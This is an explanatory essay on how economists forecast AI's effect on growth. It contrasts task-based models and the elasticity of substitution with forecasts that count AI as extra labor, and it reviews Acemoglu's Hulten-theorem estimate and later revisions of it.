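# How treating labor as one input biases forecasts of AI's economic impact

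## Tasks, production functions and substitution

Economists, AI companies and research groups publish forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth. Most state the result as extra growth per year or as a higher level of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. The forecasts range from AI adding less than one percent to productivity over a decade to the whole economy growing by 30 percent a year or more. Forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become and how quickly firms will adopt it, but much of the gap comes from how they add up the different tasks people do at work.

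The estimated gain from AI depends on how the speed-ups on separate tasks are combined. Suppose an office worker spends four hours a day drafting documents and four hours in meetings, and an AI system makes drafting ten times faster but leaves the meetings unchanged. Suppose also that documents are useless without the meetings about them, so the two kinds of work go together in fixed proportion. What used to be a full day's work now takes 0.4 hours of drafting plus 4 hours of meetings, or 4.4 hours, so in eight hours the worker gets about 1.8 times as much done (8 ÷ 4.4). Averaging the two speed-ups, 10 and 1, would put the gain at 5.5. Even if drafting took no time at all, the worker could get at most twice as much done, because each former day's work would still need four hours of meetings.

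Suppose instead that an extra draft is just as useful as a meeting. The worker would skip the meetings, draft for all eight hours and produce ten times as much. The AI system is the same in both cases, but output rises by a factor of 1.8 to 10 depending only on how well one kind of work can substitute for the other. Anyone who forecasts growth for a whole economy has to make an assumption about this, stated or not.

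### Why economists add different kinds of work together

A production function is an equation that links the inputs of a production process to its output. For a whole economy, economists usually write an aggregate production function with two inputs:

Y = F(K, L)

Here Y is output, K is all capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is all labor. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth theory for very advanced AI, start from a slightly more detailed version, Y = F(AK, BL), where A and B measure how productive each unit of capital and labor is. They assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

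Economists have decent reasons for combining surgeons, drivers and lawyers into a single input, L. Statistical agencies count hours and wages, and if an hour's wage roughly reflects what the hour produces, weighting hours by wages gives a sensible total, at least while the relative worth of different kinds of work changes slowly. Output per person in industrial countries has also grown at a fairly steady rate, and workers have received a fairly steady share of income, around two thirds according to Nakamura and Zeira (2018) in *Automation and Unemployment*, though that share has slipped in recent decades. Two inputs, capital and labor, are enough to reproduce both patterns, so economists had little reason to want more detail.

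The two-input equation is less helpful when a technology speeds up some work and leaves the rest alone. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, raise the old question of whether a better computer is like owning several of the old ones, which would raise A, or like giving its user more hours in the day, which would raise B. The equation offers no way to tell. If output instead comes from many separate tasks, a better computer makes capital more productive at the tasks computers already perform and does nothing directly for the others.

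### Models built from tasks

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Jobs are bundles of tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into "instances", such as the review of one contract, and either a person or a machine carries out each instance. This allows for an economy in which AI reviews some contracts and lawyers review the rest.

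In a task-based model, final output is made from many tasks, and firms assign each task to labor or capital, whichever costs less. Nakamura and Zeira credit David Champernowne with the first such model, in 1961. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira 1998) brought the idea into growth theory. In Zeira's model, inventions save labor but require more capital, so firms adopt them only where labor is expensive enough. If a machine reviews a contract for $30, a firm that pays workers $60 for the same review will buy the machine, but a firm in a poorer country that pays $20 will not. Inventions therefore spread first in productive countries and widen the gap between them and the rest. Wages in the remaining human tasks also rise, because the people doing them work with more capital, and higher wages make the next machine worth buying.

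Zeira's model implies that labor's share of income falls to zero in the long run and that growth comes entirely from additional inputs, with none left over to attribute to better technology. Nakamura and Zeira later acknowledged that both implications conflict with the historical record. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, a working paper that became a 2018 article, avoid a vanishing labor share by letting new tasks appear while machines take over old ones. They order tasks by how good people are at them. Machines are technically able to do the tasks below a certain point, and for those tasks firms compare the rental cost of a machine with the wage divided by the worker's productivity. Only people can do the tasks above that point. New tasks are added at the top, as happened when railroads and steamships created work for engineers, machinists and conductors.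 If automation and new tasks advance at the same pace, labor's share stays stable.

Adding up the tasks in this model gives output as a function of total capital and total labor, so the familiar two-input function is a legitimate summary of an economy made of tasks. But its weights depend on which tasks machines perform, and they change whenever a task moves between workers and machines. Automation can therefore raise output and lower wages at the same time, because it crowds workers into fewer tasks. In the two-input model with constant returns, by contrast, more productive machines always raise wages.

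### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how well one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If drafting becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to meetings, firms use about σ percent more drafting relative to meetings. At σ = 0 the two go together in fixed proportion. As σ becomes very large they approach perfect substitutes. Most of the models in this field assume that σ stays the same however much the quantities change, which gives the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. For drafting (D) and meetings (M) it reads:

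Y = [ω^(1/σ) · D^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−ω)^(1/σ) · M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight ω is the initial share of total cost that goes to drafting, which is one half in the example. Some authors use ρ instead of σ, where σ = 1/(1−ρ).

What σ does is easiest to see through the cost share, the fraction of total cost (or, for an economy, of GDP) that goes to a task. Suppose drafting halves in price. Firms then use 2^σ times as much of it relative to meetings. With σ = 0.5 they use about 41 percent more at half the price, so spending on drafting falls by 29 percent relative to spending on meetings. With σ = 2 they use four times as much, and relative spending doubles. Korinek and colleagues write the general rule for the cost share s of a task as:

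s = ω · (c/P)^(1−σ)

Here c is what the task now costs compared with the start, and P is the same comparison for output as a whole. When a task becomes cheap, c/P drops below 1 and everything depends on the sign of the exponent:

- If σ is below 1, the exponent is positive and the cheap task's share shrinks. Economists call such tasks complements.
- If σ equals 1, the exponent is zero and the share does not move. This is the Cobb-Douglas function.
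- If σ is above 1, the exponent is negative and the cheap task's share grows. Such tasks are substitutes.

Applied to the office worker, who can divide the eight hours afresh after drafting becomes ten times faster, the formulas give the following results.

| σ between drafting and meetings | Output compared with before | Share of the day spent drafting | Output if drafting took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
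| 0 (fixed proportion) | 1.8 times | 9% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 24% | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 50% | no limit |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 91% | no limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 10 times | 100% | no limit |

The simple average of 5.5 matches the result at σ = 2 because averaging speed-ups by cost share gives the right answer only if the tasks are fairly strong substitutes. The last column matters most for long-run forecasts. When σ is below 1, the slow task sets a ceiling on the overall gain. Such a task is a bottleneck, or what the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls a weak link. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than the ones people had in the 1970s, but their users are nowhere near that much more productive because someone still has to decide what to compute.

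Historically, shares have moved both ways. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Matthew Barnett contrasts farming with British textiles. Agriculture made up most of GDP in many pre-industrial societies, but it became vastly more productive and now accounts for 1 to 2 percent of US GDP. Powered looms and spinning machines also made cloth much cheaper, but the textile industry grew into a central part of Britain's economy during the Industrial Revolution. Farming looks like a case of σ below 1, and textiles like a case of σ above 1. Neither case measures σ cleanly, because people spend a smaller part of their income on food as they get richer, whatever its price, and British mills sold much of their cloth abroad.

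Two different elasticities of substitution are often written with the same letter. One is between tasks, such as drafting and meetings, and the other is between capital and labor in the economy as a whole. When wages rise, firms can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, and they can also give machines more tasks. The capital–labor elasticity reflects both responses and the elasticity between tasks only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat the capital–labor elasticity as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. Trammell and Korinek put the capital–labor elasticity at no more than 1 today, which means that the limited supply of workers holds back output growth. If AI made capital a perfect substitute for labor, the production function would become Y = AK + BL, where A measures how many machines a machine can build in a year. Capital could then multiply without any new workers,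 and output would grow along with it.

The choice of σ is also tied to how a model handles new tasks. Nakamura and Zeira assume that firms adopt every new task, which requires σ between tasks to be above 1. Jones and Tonetti set σ well below 1, so an additional essential task could reduce output by adding another potential weak link. They therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and count inventions as better ways of doing old ones. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

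### Productivity and takeoff speed

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that capital and labor do not account for. Its growth rate is the growth of output minus the growth of capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income. Jones and Tonetti report that TFP in the US private business sector grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, with capital receiving about 35 percent of income and labor 65 percent. Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grows when TFP grows and also when each worker has more capital.

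The same forecast can look about 50% larger when stated as labor productivity growth instead of TFP growth. Better technology makes investment more worthwhile, so a rise in TFP usually brings more capital with it. If capital eventually grows in step with output, one extra point of TFP growth becomes about 1.5 points of labor productivity growth (1 divided by labor's 0.65 share of income).

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI progress or economic growth accelerates once AI can do a substantial share of work. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that AI systems improving their own software would be enough by itself to keep AI progress accelerating. Whether GDP would accelerate at the same pace depends on how much of the economy such systems can reach. Explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising. In some models output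 becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity.

Growth rates also make it hard to see how large these claims are. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest thinking first about the level of output. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year. US growth has averaged roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

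### The range of forecasts

Current forecasts and scenarios run from barely noticeable to unprecedented:

- Daron Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, state as less than 2 percent of extra US GDP in ten years.
- Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) arrive at 0.7 points a year with the same formula as Acemoglu, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains.
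- Economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public gave a median forecast of 2.5 percent annual GDP growth in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026.
- Goldman Sachs analysts expected 1.5 points of extra growth a year in 2023, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2.8 points, according to the list compiled by Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*.
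- Moll and Imas consider total growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.
- Korinek and colleagues offer three scenarios without probabilities, with GDP in 2030 higher by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent than it would be without AI.
- Jones and Tonetti have incomes 13 percent above trend by 2060 if AI continues past patterns, and explosive growth by about that date if the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry.
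- Barnett calculates that automating all remote work would at least double US GDP and more likely multiply it by ten.
- Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a singularity within six years in a simulation with fully automated software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent and beyond.

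Some of these figures refer to TFP, some to GDP, and some to the world rather than the United States, but they would still differ widely if converted to the same unit. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year for ten years leaves an economy about 1 percent larger than it would have been, while growth of 30 percent a year for ten years leaves it almost 14 times as large as it started. The evidence to date does not show which forecast is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that the effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far. Korinek and colleagues make a similar observation about the labor market, and note that muted effects are consistent both with AI's impact staying modest and with the opening years of a much more extreme change.

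## Forecasts that count AI as more labor

Most forecasts of very fast growth assume that if an AI system can do what a worker does, making more AI systems amounts to adding workers. Forecasters who take this view estimate how many AI workers there could be, add them to the human workforce and use a production function to calculate output, all without needing a list of tasks.

### Labor that investment can buy

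Growth in rich countries is steady today partly because investment can add machines but not people. A firm with ten employees gains less from its eleventh computer than it did from its tenth. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and because of it, investment alone cannot sustain growth. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and output per person rises only if technology improves.

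Trammell and Korinek, whose review came out in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, show how this limit disappears if machines can do everything workers do. They start from the perfect-substitutes function, Y = AK + BL, with a fixed number of workers L. The argument takes four steps:

1. One more machine adds A to yearly output whether the economy has a thousand machines or a billion, so returns to capital do not diminish.
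2. The economy saves a share s of its output and turns it into new machines, while a share d of existing machines wears out each year. The stock of machines changes by sY − dK a year.
3. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of the stock: sA + sBL/K − d.
4. The number of workers is fixed, so BL/K shrinks toward zero as machines accumulate, and growth settles at sA − d.

Suppose a machine produces output worth its own cost every year (A = 1), the economy saves 25 percent of its output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Output eventually grows 20 percent a year without any improvement in technology. If A also improves, the growth rate keeps rising. Workers' share of income falls to zero, but wages need not fall, because each worker still adds B to output. Trammell and Korinek compare the machines to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population, whose arrival leaves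 wages unchanged once investment has caught up.

The speed of growth depends heavily on A, the yearly output per dollar of capital. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion, which implies roughly 40 cents of GDP a year per dollar of capital, even with workers' help. At A = 0.4, the same saving and wear would give growth of only 5 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can replace people and are also cheap relative to what they produce.

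Erdil and Besiroglu then calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to become explosive, which they define as output growing by more than 30 percent a year. They use a Cobb-Douglas function in which labor, human and artificial together, has a weight of 0.7 and other capital 0.3, and they let investment buy either AI workers or other capital. Labor and other capital are not perfect substitutes here, but returns still do not diminish because both can now grow along with output. Growth is explosive if an AI worker as productive as the average American costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is again the saving rate. They put the actual cost at about $15,000, based on the price of AI hardware and an estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, the economy would have to save about 20 percent of its output, in line with what Western countries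 have saved historically.

This estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain. It also treats wear and obsolescence as small, which is optimistic for chips that become outdated within a few years. But Erdil and Besiroglu also hold the price of hardware constant, while the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

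Skeptics often reply that something other than labor, such as land or energy, would run short. Trammell and Korinek add such a fixed input with a 5 percent share of income, since natural resources currently receive less than that. Growth then no longer speeds up without limit, but technology that improves by 1 percent a year would raise output by 20 percent a year in the long run, compared with about 1.5 percent today. This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and everything else. With a lower value, land would eventually stop growth, though Trammell and Korinek do not expect this limit to bind in the foreseeable future.

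Trammell and Korinek point out that machines that replace workers do not have to be cheap when they first appear, because rising wages would eventually make them worth buying, as in Zeira's model. This argument does not establish when that would happen, so it supports a claim about the long run much better than a forecast for the 2030s.

### Automating remote work only

Complete replacement of workers is an extreme case, and robots lag behind software. Matthew Barnett's 2025 calculation for Epoch AI covers a narrower case, in which AI takes over only remote work, defined as all work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection.

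To estimate how much work can be done remotely, Barnett had OpenAI's GPT-4o model label the job tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o classed 34 percent of tasks as remote. The economists Dingel and Neiman had earlier estimated that people could do 37 percent of US jobs, accounting for 46 percent of wages, entirely from home. In Barnett's data, however, the five most important tasks are all remote in only 13 percent of occupations. Most remote work is in occupations that also require in-person work.

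Barnett then divides all labor into two kinds, remote (R) and non-remote (N), and joins them in a CES function. With output and both kinds of labor set to 1 at the start, it reads:

Y = [0.34 · R^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.66 · N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Every AI system that does remote work adds to R, which Barnett multiplies by 100 to 1,000. The result depends mostly on σ between remote and non-remote work. No one had measured it directly, so Barnett used three indirect sources:

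- During the pandemic about a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. Barnett argues that output would have fallen much further if the two kinds of work were strong complements. Fitting the function to US data since 2008 gives σ = 12.9. Barnett does not trust the exact number, only that σ is well above 1.
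- Jobs that require a college education are especially likely to be remote, so substitution between skilled and unskilled labor is a plausible stand-in. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most lay between 1 and 3, but also that researchers tended to publish the lower ones, which suggests a true value closer to 4.
- For a pessimistic lower bound Barnett takes 0.5, a value economists often use for substitution between food and other goods. A hungry person gets little help from extra housing or transport.

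Barnett ran the function at σ = 0.5 and σ = 10, assuming that half of the displaced remote workers move to non-remote tasks. GDP roughly doubles at σ = 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at σ = 10. If spread over a decade, those increases mean annual growth of about 7 percent and more than 25 percent, respectively. The table applies the same function to a wider set of values, with 1,000 times as much remote labor.

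| σ between remote and non-remote work | Output if no displaced workers move | If half move | If all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 10.5 times | 12 times | 14 times |
| 4 | 240 times | 240 times | 240 times |
| 10 | 300 times | 300 times | 300 times |

When σ is below 1, the number of AI workers hardly matters. At σ = 0.5, multiplying remote labor by either 100 or 1,000 raises output to only about 1.5 times its original level, because non-remote work caps it at 1/0.66 times that level. Adding people to non-remote work helps more, so it matters a great deal whether a displaced accountant can become an electrician. At σ = 10, output rises to about 30 times its original level with 100 times as much remote labor and 300 times with 1,000 times as much, and it makes almost no difference where the displaced workers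 go.

Barnett thinks the high case is more likely, because a σ below 1 seems to conflict with evidence from the pandemic and with the estimates for skilled labor. The function also has constant returns to scale. Barnett considers this conservative because larger economies have historically produced more new technology. For these reasons, Barnett does not rule out a hundredfold expansion of US GDP.

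The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high σ. Payroll clerks who began working from home did the same tasks in a different place, which reveals little about whether more payroll work could make up for a shortage of nurses. Barnett acknowledges that many in-person tasks may have been suitable for remote work all along, but replies that AI could then take over more of the economy, so the gain would be large either way. The size of that gain could still vary widely. If σ is 0.5, output rises tenfold only if remote work makes up about 68 percent of the economy and every displaced worker moves to in-person work, or 90 percent if none do. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that σ would not stay constant as remote labor became abundant.

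The supply of AI workers is uncertain too. Barnett assumes that a digital worker needs 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of the figure Erdil and Besiroglu use. Ten billion of them would need about 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, which Barnett thinks possible in the early 2030s. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if the agents used the most advanced models, or billions if they used efficient open models. A third of the US labor force is about 55 million people, so multiplying remote labor by even 100 would take more than five billion full-time workers. The most advanced agents would fall far short of that in 2027, even if they worked around the clock. Efficient open models might come close, if they could do the work.

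### The case for keeping labor in one piece

Supporters of aggregate models value them partly for their transparency. Anyone can redo Barnett's calculation in a few minutes, see that the answer depends heavily on σ, and try a different value. A more detailed model has more assumptions, and each gives the modeler another way to steer the result.

Potlogea and Ho ran into this problem with GATE, a larger simulation of AI automation that Epoch AI released in 2025. GATE has separate tasks, with σ between them of about 0.6, but the rapid growth of AI labor again produces the acceleration. In the default version, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three constraints that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers cannot switch tasks. Growth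 was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. They worry that adding ever more constraints would force the model toward a preferred answer. Yet the default version has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and it puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. The simulation leaves out something that slows growth in the real economy.

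Aggregate models also offer an explanation of growth over thousands of years. Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), notes that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, more output supported more people, who produced more output and ideas. In the late 19th century, families in richer countries began having fewer children even as incomes rose. Extra output no longer created extra workers, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since. In this account, AI workers would restore the link because an economy could again turn output into labor, much faster than by raising children.

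As further evidence, Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth in world output stopped accelerating in the 20th century as population growth slowed, and that the fastest sustained growth on record, about 3 percent a year, is close to the fastest population growth. They also calculate that returns to scale would still be increasing if doubling all machines and AI workers raised output by only about 60 percent, because part of the extra output would fund research. They accept that the data for the distant past are disputed and that other explanations, such as better institutions, deserve some weight. In an interview for Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Philip Trammell raised a related concern that the debate about explosive growth has relied heavily on one model, in which a shortage of research inputs holds technology back.

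This history supports only limited conclusions about AI. Every extra person in the past could plow, cook, build and invent, so population growth added labor to all tasks at once. AI that can do only a third of tasks does not add labor in the same way, and the historical record has no close equivalent.

If AI could do every task, the details of tasks would stop mattering. In a task model that Trammell and Korinek present, machines and people are interchangeable within any task that machines can do. If machines can do all tasks, firms can spread machines and workers evenly across them, so no task is a bottleneck and output is simply K + L (machines plus workers), whatever the elasticity between tasks. Trammell and Korinek argue that new tasks would not change this for long, because people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that match all of them could do the new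 tasks too. Jones, who stresses weak links, likewise expects growth to accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. But the argument applies only at or near full automation, so it does not support Barnett's calculation, in which people still do 66 percent of today's tasks. It also assumes that customers do not insist on a human. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports and religious services as possible exceptions.

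In 2026 the basic theory was not in serious dispute. Moll and Imas think double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, but they accept that a textbook growth model with ordinary-looking parameters produces a growth explosion once capital replaces labor. They quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Some who expect very fast growth no longer treat labor as a single input. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that lumping barristers and bricklayers together makes little sense for a world that no longer needs human labor. It instead uses input-output analysis, which tracks what industries buy from one another.

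Erdil treats the growth theory and its timing as separate questions. In 2023, he and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. In November 2026, Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, discussed timing in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

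## Forecasts that add up cost savings task by task

Barnett's calculation starts from a number of AI workers, while other economists start from the tasks that AI makes cheaper. They estimate what share of the economy's spending goes to those tasks and what fraction of that spending AI will save, then multiply the two. The best-known forecast of this kind is by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. His calculation leaves out σ, which causes little error as long as the savings on each task are modest.

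### Hulten's theorem

Multiplying a saving by a share of spending looks like rough arithmetic, but a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978 justifies it for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, give it in this form:

d log TFP = λ₁ · d log A₁ + λ₂ · d log A₂ + …

Here A₁ is the efficiency of the first producer in the economy, λ₁ is that producer's sales as a fraction of GDP, and the sum runs over all producers. For small changes, "d log" means the percentage change. If a producer with sales equal to 5 percent of GDP becomes 1 percent more efficient, TFP rises by 0.05 percent.

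To see why, take an economy that produces $100 million a year and spends $5 million of it on drafting documents. Suppose drafting becomes 1 percent more efficient:

1. Firms can produce the same documents as before with about $50,000 less labor and equipment.
2. In a competitive economy, firms hire workers and rent equipment until the last dollar they spend adds exactly one dollar of output. Inputs worth $50,000 therefore add about $50,000 of output wherever firms use them next.
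3. Total output rises by $50,000, or 0.05 percent, which is the 1 percent gain multiplied by drafting's 5 percent share.

Firms might also respond to cheaper drafting by ordering more drafts and holding fewer meetings. If drafting gets only slightly cheaper, this shift adds almost nothing to the savings. Before the improvement, firms had already divided their spending so that moving a dollar from meetings to drafting gained them nothing, and a slight move away from the best division has almost no effect on their costs. This is the envelope theorem, and it is why σ does not appear in the formula.

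The same reasoning explains why tasks should be weighted by spending rather than by hours. A 1 percent saving on an hour of surgery frees inputs worth far more elsewhere than the same saving on an hour of filing. Spending reflects this difference only if prices reflect costs, so the theorem applies to efficient economies. When a firm with market power charges well above cost, spending on its product no longer measures what the inputs could produce in another use.

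Sales shares can add up to more than 1 because firms sell to one another. For example, the steel in a car counts in both the steelmaker's sales and the carmaker's. Forecasts about AI usually avoid this complication by dividing GDP among tasks, so each dollar of cost counts once.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu circulated his forecast as a draft in 2024. In the published version, Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the TFP gain as the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Each of those two numbers is itself a product, so the forecast has four inputs:

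- **Exposure, 19.9 percent.** This is the share of GDP that comes from tasks on which AI could save a significant amount of time. It comes from a 2023 study of large language models by Eloundou and colleagues.
- **Profitability, 23 percent.** AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than the worker. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that, at the prices of the time, US firms would gain from adopting AI in only 23 percent of the tasks that computer vision could do. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6 percent of GDP.
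- **Saving on labor, 27 percent.** This is the average of two results, a 14 percent productivity gain for customer service workers with an AI assistant and a 40 percent gain for professionals using ChatGPT.
- **Labor's share of the cost, 53.5 percent.** AI saves workers' time, but exposed tasks also use buildings and equipment, on which it saves nothing.

The product is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over the decade. The 2024 draft had 0.71 percent, mainly because it put labor's share at 57 percent. Readers can easily mistake these numbers for annual rates. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution post on the draft, Tyler Cowen pointed out that 0.71 percent in ten years is 0.07 percent a year, and added that 0.71 points a year would have seemed a plausible estimate.

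Acemoglu regards even 0.66 percent as an upper limit. The experiments behind the 27 percent all involved what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, in which an AI system can learn from clear examples of success. In a hard-to-learn task, the right decision depends on context, and no objective measure shows whether the worker made it. It is easy to check whether a customer got a working password, for example, but a manager who reorganizes a department may never find out whether another plan would have been better. Allowing for smaller savings on hard tasks lowers the forecast by about a fifth, to 0.53 percent. That would happen if, for example, a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a fifth as much on them as on the rest.

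For GDP, which also rises with the extra investment, Acemoglu's current figure is 1 to 1.5 percent.

### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (June 2024), Aghion and Bunel put their own numbers into the formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs, as the MIT Stone Center lists them, and changes one at a time.

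| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Profitability | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labor | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

No single change is outlandish, but the formula multiplies them, so 3.0 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07 comes to about ten.

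Exposure makes the most difference. Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require rather than the tasks people do. That study does not give a share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel assume that exposed work is spread fairly evenly across the economy. A third study, which rates individual tasks as Eloundou and colleagues do, found 18.5 percent for advanced countries. The gap between roughly 20 and 60 percent therefore comes largely from how researchers measure exposure and is weak evidence of what AI can do.

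Aghion and Bunel's case on profitability is much better. Acemoglu's 23 percent figure depends on the cost of AI staying fixed for ten years. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated the effect of falling costs, and Aghion and Bunel combine this with an estimate that computing gets 22 percent cheaper each year. At that rate, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within a decade. If costs halved every year, about 80 percent would be.

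Their estimate of labor savings includes a study that found a 56 percent gain for programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrowly defined. They also use a gain of 25 percent instead of 14 for customer service workers, because the gain grew over the first few months. Both choices are defensible, but all three studies measured people doing tasks that suited the AI tool.

Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, depending on which published estimate they use for each input. As a check, they also compared AI with earlier technologies, without using tasks. If AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth. If it matched digital technology in the United States around 2000, it would add 0.8 points. Labor productivity usually rises by more than TFP, so these figures are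 closer to the TFP estimate of 0.68 than they look.

Others have used the method with different inputs. OECD economists estimate 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year for the United States, as summarized in Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity?* (2025). Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) includes a wider range of affected occupations and adds an adoption timeline based on how the commercial web and cloud computing spread. The timeline projects when the gains will arrive, whereas Acemoglu's calculation gives only a total for the decade.

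### The 2024 inputs in 2026

Acemoglu's 27 percent figure is the most out of date. It comes from studies of early chatbots and of an assistant that suggested replies to customer service workers, who still ran the conversation. By 2026, AI agents were completing whole pieces of work, especially in software. Acemoglu acknowledged to the Washington Post, in remarks excerpted by MIT News, that there had been an acceleration at the end of 2025 and the beginning of 2026, and that agentic models were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks.

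If AI saved 80 percent of the labor on the affected tasks instead of 27 percent, the formula would still give only 2 percent over ten years. The first two inputs limit the gain to 4.6 percent of GDP, so a much larger forecast would require AI to spread to more tasks.

The cost comparison behind the 23 percent is also out of date, because AI has become far cheaper since, and it covers only computer vision. But besides the model, a firm has to pay for connecting the system to its records, checking the system's work and changing how people do their jobs. Carollo and colleagues found that most US firms were still using AI lightly or not at all in 2026, so 23 percent may be a better estimate of actual use than of profitable use.

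The 20 percent exposure figure is based on a 2023 judgment about language models, made before they could operate software on their own. Most later forecasters keep it as their low case. Korinek and colleagues use 20, 30 and 50 percent in their three scenarios. Anthropic's estimate, based on records of how people use Claude, is 0.7 to 1.8 points a year according to *AI Economics* (2026). It applies to a similar share of wages as Acemoglu's but assumes much greater time savings.

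Acemoglu has kept to his forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu still expected about 0.55 percent of extra TFP over a decade, the 2024 draft's figure for hard tasks, and profitable automation of about 5 percent of tasks. In April, he said that widespread automation would not come within the next few years (Hemmadi 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In an October online debate, collected by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he called AI potentially very important and its capabilities impressive, but suggested that the labs might be building "distorted intelligence" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it.

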